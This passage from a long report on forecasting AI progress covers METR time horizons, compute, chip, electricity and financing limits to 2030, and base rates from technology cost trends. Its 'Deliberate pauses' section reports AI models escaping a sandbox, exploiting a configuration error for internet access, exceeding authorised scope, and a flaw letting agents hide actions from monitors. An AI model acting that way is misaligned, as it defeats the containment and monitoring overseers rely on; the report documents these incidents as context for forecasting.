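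The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent models' horizons are overstated, and part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

A test in this state can itself produce a plateau. Successive models would score close to the length of its longest tasks, and a logistic curve fitted to those scores would level off because of the test's limits. The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 16 for Mythos Preview is less than half a doubling and could look like a slowdown, but 16 hours is only a lower bound. The warning also came two months before the date when the second Pennsylvania model diverges from METR's exponential, so the old tasks could not test that model's main prediction.

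METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a program can check.

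METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them than on coding. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

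## Computing power, electricity and money as limits on AI to 2030

The computing power that AI companies use for research has grown about as fast as METR's time horizons, and it may be the main reason the horizons have grown. Each increase takes more chips, electricity and money. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends on how long companies can keep adding computing power, and on how much AI progress would slow if they couldn't.

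### A model of a computing slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the computation available for experiments sets the pace. Their argument then takes three lines:

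- growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training computation + growth of algorithmic efficiency)
- growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental computation
- growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of computation

In the first line, γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training computation or efficiency rises by 1%. The second line comes from a standard economic model of research, in which ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so efficiency improves at a steady rate only if experiments keep growing. The third line combines the first two and assumes that training and experiments grow at the same rate. If γ and r are constant, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time.

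Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because horizons and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This is weak evidence on its own, since any two exponential trends would give a constant γ. So they also compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but were trained with the same methods, so differences in horizon should come from computation alone. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against computation on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

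A single slope nearly fit both model families. It explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after the researchers corrected for Meta's use of the same text to train every size of model. But the lines levelled off slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Neither family consists of reasoning models, which have driven much of the recent progress. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

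The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. Under these projections, computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% success, the delay would be seven years. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer. For example, 50% success on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

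An example shows where such long delays come from. Suppose an advance needs a horizon four doublings above today's, and each doubling takes seven months. It should arrive in 28 months. If growth halves after 12 months, the remaining 16 months of progress take 32, and the advance arrives after 44. In general,

delay = months left on the old trend when the slowdown starts × (1/f − 1),

where f is the new growth rate as a fraction of the old one. The table applies this to a halving of growth after 12 months.

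| Doublings needed | Arrival at 7 months per doubling | With slowdown | Arrival at 4 months per doubling | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | 16 | 8 months | 8 |
| 4 | 28 months | 44 | 16 months | 20 |
| 6 | 42 months | 72 | 24 months | 36 |

The further away an advance is when the slowdown starts, the longer the slowdown delays it. This is why the delay is longer for 80% success than for 50%. If an advance arrives before the slowdown, the limit doesn't delay it.

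### How the model has fared since 2025

The right-hand half of the table is now more relevant. METR's 2026 figures put the doubling time of models' horizons since 2023 at 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. According to Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's computation and its models' horizons had grown at almost the same rate. If that had continued, its computation would also have grown about sevenfold a year. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

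On METR's older set of tasks, the horizon grew 4.6-fold a year, much closer to the model's prediction. Either the new tasks exaggerate the acceleration, or something other than computation sped up progress, with reinforcement learning the obvious candidate. If companies got a one-off gain by shifting computation to reinforcement learning, the horizon would still depend on computation afterwards.

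Either way, the date of 2033 looks too late. METR measured a horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026. If horizons keep growing from there at the recent or the long-run pace, AI will be able to do month-long tasks sometime between mid-2027 and the spring of 2028, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown could still delay AI's ability to do longer tasks or to succeed more often.

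OpenAI's spending has also risen steeply since it made the projections. Its president testified that its spending on computation would triple from 2025 to 2026, reaching $50 billion. That is still consistent with the forecast, which put the slowdown two years later.

The assumption that research gets a constant share of a company's computation may not hold. Epoch AI estimated that AI's electricity use was split about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only three- to fourfold. If companies use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, computation for research will grow more slowly than total computation.

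The effect of a slowdown also depends on what a forecaster measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, developers with a fixed budget eventually catch up with those who keep spending more, because hardware and algorithms improve for everyone. A time horizon has no maximum, so the gap can last. Improving reliability requires especially large increases in computation. They calculate that, under DeepMind's scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, that increase takes 2.8 years. It takes 5.6 years if the exponential growth rate halves.

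### AI systems that do AI research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out one way AI progress could outpace growth in computing power. If progress also depends on the number of researchers, AI systems could add to that number, and each improvement in AI would then speed up the next.

An appendix to their paper also counts researchers as an input to algorithmic research, using an estimate that people account for about two-thirds of that input at OpenAI and computation for the rest. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With researchers included, halving the growth of computation reduces the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%, so hiring makes little difference.

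AI agents that do research could offset slower growth in computation. If that growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, then with the appendix's numbers, the effective research workforce would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could recruit people that fast, but it might achieve such growth by running more and better AI agents.

The same equations give a rough test of whether AI research could keep speeding up with no new chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers. Research then speeds up only if r, multiplied by the share that researchers contribute, is above 1. The paper's estimates give 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64, so each round of improvement would be slower than the last. If researchers needed no computation for experiments, the figure would be 0.95, close enough to 1 that a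 small error in the estimate could change the result. The test also ignores improvements in the AI researchers' quality, which would favour acceleration.

Direct evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites a benchmark on which AI agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but did worse than people at eight-hour ones. It adds that real research has unclear goals and that testing an idea can take a long time. OpenAI's figures from later in 2026 show its agents improving quickly on four- to eight-hour research tasks but still failing about two-thirds of them.

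Bengio and colleagues also report a pilot survey on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%, or 18% if AI systems could already outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

### Forecasts of computation to 2030

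The computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, this is faster than some of the fastest technological expansions on record, including mobile phone adoption, which peaked at twofold a year, and human genome sequencing, which peaked at 3.3-fold. In 2024 the organisation examined whether fourfold growth could last until 2030, given the supply of power, chips and data, and the unavoidable delays when many chips work together. It concluded that growth could continue at that rate, and that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4.

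Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reaches a similar conclusion. It lists the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed progress up.

Bengio and colleagues agree that the growth is technically feasible and consider investment the main uncertainty. They also present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Progress could stall, as aircraft speed did; slow, as antibiotic discovery did; continue, as it did under Moore's law; or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did. The OECD considers all four plausible but gives no probabilities. The aircraft comparison fits best if AI stalls because customers or investors stop paying, since physics did not prevent faster airliners.

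### Chips and memory

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

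Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than this because they started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their computation each year while the world's triples, they will use about 40% in two and a half years and more than 80% in five. Before then, their growth has to slow towards the industry's rate.

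This slowdown, from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth, would cut the growth rate by about a third rather than half. In the Whitfill model, a seven-month doubling time would then become 10.6 months, and a four-month one would become six.

The Decoder reports that Epoch AI's 2024 analysis identified bottlenecks in chip production, including advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Adding factories is slow because a chip plant takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio and colleagues.

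Still, manufacturers can raise output quickly where they have capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. But buyers want more AI chips than they can get. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting one had risen about 30% that year.

### Electricity and grid connections

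OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI, the company expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW if current trends continue. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW, use 2 million chips and cost $200 billion. Supplying that much power to one place may not be possible. In 2024, Epoch AI expected local supplies to support runs of 1 to 5 GW, but expected that a company could draw on 2 to 45 GW by spreading a run across several regions.

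Distributed training is therefore limited by the grid as a whole rather than by the power available at one site. Bengio and colleagues judge that the United States can probably build enough power plants and links between data centres to support a 10 GW training run, and that energy will probably not stop the growth of computation before 2030. If 10 GW proves to be the limit but a run needs 16 GW, the shortfall is only about two-thirds of a doubling. In a survey they cite, the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

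In the short run, the main shortage is of sites that already have a large grid connection. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers for its new data centres, totalling 1.43 GW. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that this lets construction proceed in parallel, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for one company to obtain land, permits and power for all five.

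### Spending and revenue

Airlines gave up on supersonic flight because few passengers would pay for it, but AI companies' customers have so far paid much more each year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Revenue at May's rate would cover that spending, though not necessarily all the company's other costs.

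The companies that build most of the data centres are under more strain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but that this would still not buy enough computation to meet demand. By June the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to cover the difference.

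Lenders have been willing to finance Anthropic's expansion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for it, much of it arranged before the company's revenue took off. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips, and Broadcom, which helps to make them, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The main part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion went into the five data centre sites, and Google partly guaranteed the rent.

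Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit on AI in the near term. The loans are good evidence of that, but they depend heavily on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, two suppliers that profit from the construction. They don't show that the two companies could guarantee several times as much every year.

The investment required becomes implausible later in the decade. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have used up the existing supply of chips, sustaining fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. If investment is $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles annually, it reaches $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth.

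It doesn't forecast a halt in progress even then. If spending merely stayed level, companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models on the computing power they had.

### Time to build

Even a company with enough money can't buy a finished data centre at short notice. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table compares some past and planned record holders with that trend. Computing power is in millions of H100 chips or their equivalent.

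| Date | Site | Computing power | Trend level |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| July 2026 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Under the plans, no site would set a new record for 15 months after July 2026. Just before Goodnight, which is being built in stages, reaches its planned 2.0 million, the largest site would have less than 30% of the computing power on the trend line. But if the builders finish on time, the record would be only three to four months behind schedule by January 2028. Companies can also fill part of the gap by connecting several sites, as they would to get enough electricity. This looks like a short delay, but a forecaster who saw only the data for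 early 2027 could easily mistake it for a plateau.

### Deliberate pauses

A company can also choose to slow down when it has the chips, power and money to continue. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

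The second pause came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

That autumn the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, though the public may not have had access to it then.

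The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which is a fifth of a doubling at 131 days per doubling. The best available models would be delayed by less than that if other companies kept working. A pause delays later advances by roughly its own length, but a law that permanently halved the growth of computation would have a much larger effect because the delay would keep growing, as in the Whitfill model.

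These pauses are a poor guide to how long future ones will last. OpenAI resumed training when it was satisfied with its own repairs, but the conditions for resuming could be stricter if a regulator set them or if the accident were more serious. More capable models may also be harder to contain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

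## How often technology trends continue: evidence from many technologies

A forecaster who can't tell which constraint on AI will take hold first can still ask how often trends in other technologies have stalled. A fair count has to cover many technologies and apply the same forecasting rule to each. Clock speed, supersonic airliners and optical lithography are a poor sample for this, because people remember them for whether their limits held. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs come closest to a fair count.

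### Forecasts from five years of data

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of yearly costs or prices, for products as different as transistors, beer and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 in which the cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. For each test, they estimated the trend from five consecutive yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check against the actual costs.

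Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. A drift of −0.50, for example, means that the cost typically falls by 39% a year. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a silicon shortage makes solar modules 30% more expensive, the model predicts that the price will resume its old rate of decline from the new, higher level. A straight line fitted to the past prices would instead predict a return to the line.

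To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change. The error in the logarithm of the cost, for a forecast t years ahead based on m yearly changes, has a variance of

K² × (t + t²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which pile up year after year. The second comes from having misjudged the drift, a mistake that repeats itself every year. The second term is the larger one whenever a forecast looks further ahead than the data behind it looks back, as a ten-year forecast from five years of data does.

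K also has to be estimated, from only five changes. Farmer and Lafond show that, as a result, the errors divided by their estimated standard deviation should follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal distribution but makes large errors more likely, especially when m is small.

The sample is less varied than one might expect from 6,391 forecasts. Long series allow far more forecasts than short ones, and the longest, 79 years of American milk prices, accounts for 1,270 of them. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals and metals, and most of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, before the 1973 oil crisis. Farmer and Lafond checked, however, that their main results hold when they weight every technology equally and when they remove half the technologies at random.

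### The chance of a stall

To get a base rate from the formula, we can define a stall as a decade in which a technology's cost halves less than half as many times as its trend predicts. The price of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24 over 38 years of data. Ten more years of that trend would lower the natural logarithm of the price by 5.0, so the price would fall 148-fold, or halve 7.2 times. In a stall, the logarithm would fall by less than 2.5, so the price would fall less than about 12-fold.

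A forecaster with only five yearly changes faces a standard deviation of

0.24 × √(10 + 100/5) = 1.31.

An error of 2.5 is 1.90 times as large as this, and with 4 degrees of freedom the chance of a bigger one in that direction is 6.5%. With all 37 yearly changes, the standard deviation is

0.24 × √(10 + 100/37) = 0.86.

The error now has to exceed 2.92 standard deviations, with 36 degrees of freedom, and the chance of that falls to 0.3%. So most of the risk in the first calculation comes from not knowing the trend well.

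Both figures are too low. When Farmer and Lafond compared their plain formula with the actual errors, the average squared error was about twice what it predicted. The likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs. They could match the errors at nearly all horizons by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With that correction, the chance of a stall rises to about 11% with five yearly changes and 1.8% with 37. (The correction is only approximate for short windows.)

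The table repeats the calculation for three other products from the same data, using all the years on record.

| Product | Average fall in price per year | Yearly changes, m | Chance of a stall, plain formula | Chance of a stall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 37 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Black-and-white televisions | 7% | 21 | 13% | 20% |
| Solar modules | 10% | 33 | 18% | 25% |
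| Aluminium | 2% | 39 | 36% | 40% |

The transistor is an exception. The chance of a stall depends on the size of the drift relative to the size of the shocks, and in most technologies the two are similar, because technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship. A technology on that line with a drift of −0.10 and 15 yearly changes on record has an 18% chance of a stall in the next ten years. One in five is therefore a reasonable initial estimate of the chance that a steadily falling cost will stall within ten years.

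That figure includes ordinary bad luck, so stalls caused by a real limit must be rarer. The model gives the same chance of a decade with more than one and a half times the expected progress. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast, a possible sign that limits occasionally slowed progress. But few of the series are long enough to test this properly.

Farmer and Lafond also tried longer windows of past data. The forecasts kept improving up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could use without losing over two-thirds of the technologies. If rates of progress often shifted permanently, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. It is therefore usually a mistake to discard most of a trend because the last few years look different.

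### Time or production

Costs may fall with the amount produced rather than with time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane dropped by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. If a product gets 20% cheaper with each such doubling, and cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% a year. If the market fills up and the next doubling takes 20 years, the cost falls by about 1% a year. On this view, saturated demand can stall a cost trend even when the technology has not reached a physical limit.

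Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found in hindcasts that Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, with a plain time trend close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested 51 products and also found little difference, even though they gave Wright's rule the true future production figures. The results were similar because cumulative production usually grew exponentially too, and in that case the two rules predict the same thing. Their predictions would differ if production stopped growing, which is when a forecaster would want to know which rule was right, but the data contain few such cases.

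Some evidence counts against relying on production alone. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee's group, which found large improvements in technologies that had barely entered production. The group also found that costs fell exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially.

### Solar and nuclear power

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use on a satellite two years later. By 2013, Farmer and Lafond report, the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, while electricity from new American nuclear plants had become two or three times as expensive.

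The solar forecast started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity, with a drift of −0.10 per year and a K of 0.15. The logarithm of the price was expected to fall by 1.7 by 2030, which gives a median price of 15 cents. The corrected standard deviation over those 17 years is 1.03, so the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.13. A price still at 82 cents in 2030 would be 1.65 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, which gives the 5% chance of no improvement.

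So far, prices have fallen faster than the median forecast. For 2024, the same method gives a median of 27 cents, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.24. By the end of that year, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, or seven to eight cents in 2013 dollars. That is near the bottom of the range and already well below the median forecast for 2030. Chinese export prices are lower than what buyers pay in some other countries, so the comparison slightly overstates progress. This is still a good result for a method that used only past prices, although such a wide range was likely to include the actual price.

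For several decades, experts in the United States forecast nuclear power costs that were consistently too low, by roughly a factor of three. Extrapolating from actual costs would have predicted further increases. Nuclear power is often cited as a warning against extrapolating trends, and that warning applies to the amount of power produced rather than to its cost. Farmer and Lafond note that a forecast made in 1980 from past production alone would have been far more optimistic than one made today. The rising cost was a sign that production might not keep growing as it had.

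No law of physics explains the difference. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, and that this has affected the price of both coal and nuclear power. A nuclear plant built in 1985 was in some respects a different product from one built in 1965, and a series of costs per kilowatt-hour doesn't capture the change.

Nuclear power also shows the main weakness of the hindcasts. It is one of the 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped because the costs showed no significant improvement. They could see the whole record when they chose which series to keep, but a forecaster in 1965 could not have known which group nuclear power would end up in. A fifth of the series failed the test, but many of those are commodities such as crude oil, sugar and maize, which few people would have expected to get steadily cheaper, so a fifth is probably too high as a failure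 rate for new technologies. The true rate isn't zero, though, and the collection leaves out technologies that never reached the market. The one-in-five chance of a stall therefore applies only to a technology that has already shown sustained progress.

### Ceilings in energy forecasts

Energy forecasters have often assumed that solar power would soon reach its limits. When Farmer and Lafond were writing, the International Energy Agency had just raised its projection of solar panels' share of electricity in 2050 from 11% to 16%, in its most favourable scenario for renewables. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) puts solar output in 2024 at 1.9 trillion kilowatt-hours, already about 6% of the world's electricity. Wagenvoort also notes that the agency has repeatedly had to raise its projections for electric cars.

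Many of the large computer models behind climate policy contain explicit ceilings on progress. A common one is a floor cost, a price below which solar power can never fall however much the world builds. Wagenvoort examined the scenarios in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In most scenarios from one model, called AIM, a solar plant seems to cost no less than $1,287 per kilowatt in 2050. In another, IMAGE, the cost never drops below $2,500. (Both figures are in 2010 dollars.) Large solar plants finished in 2024 cost about $700 per kilowatt on average worldwide, so costs fell below both floors more than 25 years before 2050. Other models had much lower floors, down to $220, which solar plants have yet to reach.

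Some modellers also limited how fast renewables could spread. One set of scenarios capped the rise in their share of electricity at 1.4 percentage points a year from 2020, but the actual rise has exceeded 1.5 points a year since 2022. Wagenvoort accepts that such constraints often represent real difficulties, such as building power lines and coping with cloudy days, but objects that modellers entered them as fixed numbers with little justification. Wagenvoort credits Way and colleagues, who built a simpler model from long-run cost trends, with showing how often such constraints fail to appear.

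Farmer and Lafond's exponential extrapolation of solar output was several times too high, though they offered it only as an illustration, to put the agency's figures in perspective. They extended the growth of output, which had averaged 42.5% a year for three decades, and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. On that path, its share would have been about 8% in 2024. It was a little over 2% on Wagenvoort's figures, though the two sources define energy somewhat differently, and growth had slowed to about 30% a year. The extrapolation of price, by contrast, was too cautious. Farmer and Lafond had suspected that production would depart from an exponential more readily than cost does.

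### S-curves fitted to 120 technologies

An S-curve allows for growth in the use of a technology to slow eventually, but its ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Wagenvoort tested the usual fitting methods on 10,000 simulated logistic curves with a known ceiling and random noise. When the data ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was only about 40% of the true value. The bias remained when the data covered 30% of the curve. These results are for the best case, in which the forecaster knows how the noise behaves. With a standard method that assumes the wrong kind of noise, the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it.

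This may help explain the pessimism about solar power. Estimates of the early growth rate had almost no bias, so a forecaster can fit the recent past well and still expect the growth to end much too soon. Wagenvoort's remedy is to simulate many curves with the same growth rate and noise, see how far the fits fall short on average, and scale the estimate up to match.

In a later chapter, Wagenvoort, Farmer, Lafond and another colleague test S-curves on real data. They collected 1,362 series on the use of technologies and narrowed them to 120 that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. They made forecasts from earlier points on each curve. They gave every technology the same slightly lopsided S-shape and started from the range of growth rates seen across the whole set, rather than fitting each technology from scratch.

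Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of what happened, in some cases over a century. That is impressive, because early data alone reveal little about the ceiling, and the improvement comes from using data on other technologies. But all 120 technologies had nearly completed their curves, and the team acknowledges that the collection favours successes. Someone forecasting a young technology doesn't know whether it will get that far. The forecast ranges were also somewhat too narrow, so the team widened them before applying the method to energy.

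For solar power they estimate that the world has reached 2.2% of the eventual ceiling, with a 90% range from 0.3% to 14%. For wind, which has already begun to slow, the estimate is 43%, with a range from 12% to 63%. The forecasts for 2050 reflect this difference:

| | Output in 2024 | Median forecast for 2050 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.9 | 80 | 13–470 |
| Wind | Just over 2 | 5 | 4–17 |

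The typical IPCC scenario puts solar at 7.7 trillion kilowatt-hours a year in 2050, a tenth of the median forecast and below the bottom of the forecast range.

The top of the solar range, 470 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, is less plausible because it is almost six times the useful energy the world now consumes from all sources, about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours. The method uses only the past growth of each technology and doesn't account for how much energy people might want. Demand could grow a great deal if energy became very cheap, but a forecaster who doubts a sixfold increase by 2050 has good reason to cut off the upper part of the range and base the ceiling on a separate estimate of demand.

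### Performance in place of cost

Many forecasts concern what a machine can do, and a cost trend may not reveal a stall in performance. In 2004, a forecaster using a base rate from transistor prices would have had no hint that clock speed was about to level off.

Performance also seems to improve less smoothly. In 2005, Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance improved in irregular steps separated by long pauses, rather than along the single S-curve that the standard theory predicted. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for the same pattern in 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the top 1% of each year's new products. They counted an advance whenever the best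 level so far rose by more than 26% between one year with data and the next.

Advances in consecutive years count as one episode, but 49 of the 63 episodes lasted only one year. In the three years beginning with an advance, the first year brought on average 79% of the total gain. That percentage somewhat overstates how concentrated the gains were, because M'Hamdi and Jeong chose windows that began with a large gain, so the gains in the following years were bound to look small in comparison. Steady growth of 20% a year would also never count as an advance, however large the total gain became.

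They then widened the study to 204 capabilities and tried to forecast which would advance in a given year. Capabilities advanced in 270 of 2,449 cases, or 11%. If every capability had an 11% chance of advancing each year, each would have a 56% chance of going five years without an advance and a 31% chance of going ten. So several years without an advance are weak evidence of a ceiling in this industry.

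A long wait also did not clearly make the next advance less likely. According to the Lindy argument, things can be expected to last about as long again as they already have, which would make old plateaus harder to break. The probability of an advance did fall slightly as the wait grew, but this could be because some periods were busier than others for the whole industry. When M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for that, the effect was indistinguishable from chance.

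Their forecasts did poorly. The simpler of their two methods used only the history of each capability and had a Brier score of 0.098. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an advance, 0 for none), so lower is better. Always forecasting 11% would have scored almost exactly the same. The second method added 20 measures of the products on sale, such as the number of new models and the strength of competition, and its forecasts were worse. When it forecast a 20% to 30% chance of an advance, one followed 10.7% of the time, which is the base rate.

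Steps like these are compatible with the smooth trends in cost, because irregular jumps can average out to a steady rate over 20 years, and a yearly average price blends many products that improve at different times. A forecaster may therefore be able to estimate with some confidence how far a capability will have risen in ten years, while having very little idea whether it will rise next year. But M'Hamdi and Jeong studied only components already on sale, and most of those were far from the best available. For a typical capability, only 1.5% of products came within a quarter of the leading level. An advance at the frontier can take a long time to reach the products that people buy.

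### Scored forecasts by experts

Experts can take account of limits that a trend ignores, so their forecasts should be more accurate. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel judge the results. The panel found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true on time, but fewer than half in other fields. The list could only err by being too optimistic, because Kahn and Wiener left out everything they thought unlikely.

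Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high and found the same divide, with forecasts about gathering and processing information doing much better than forecasts about machines meant to have physical effects. In both periods, computing costs had already been falling steadily for a long time, so the experts may have succeeded mainly where a simple extrapolation would have succeeded too.

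Few other technology forecasts have faced a comparable test. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for studies that extrapolated trends in technical performance and read 327 of them in full. They kept only the 25 that described their method and data clearly and checked their forecasts against data held back when fitting the trend.

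## How to put a possible limit into a forecast

Past forecasts show how often trends in general have continued, but a forecaster usually needs a probability for one particular trend. The easiest way to get one is to start with an estimate based only on the trend's age, then adjust it for the limits ahead.

### The Lindy rule

The Lindy rule takes its name from a delicatessen whose regulars speculated about how long comedians' careers would last. Under the rule, a trend that has lasted t years will last at least another s years with probability

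t / (t + s).

The trend therefore has an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI. If the trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, so it has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

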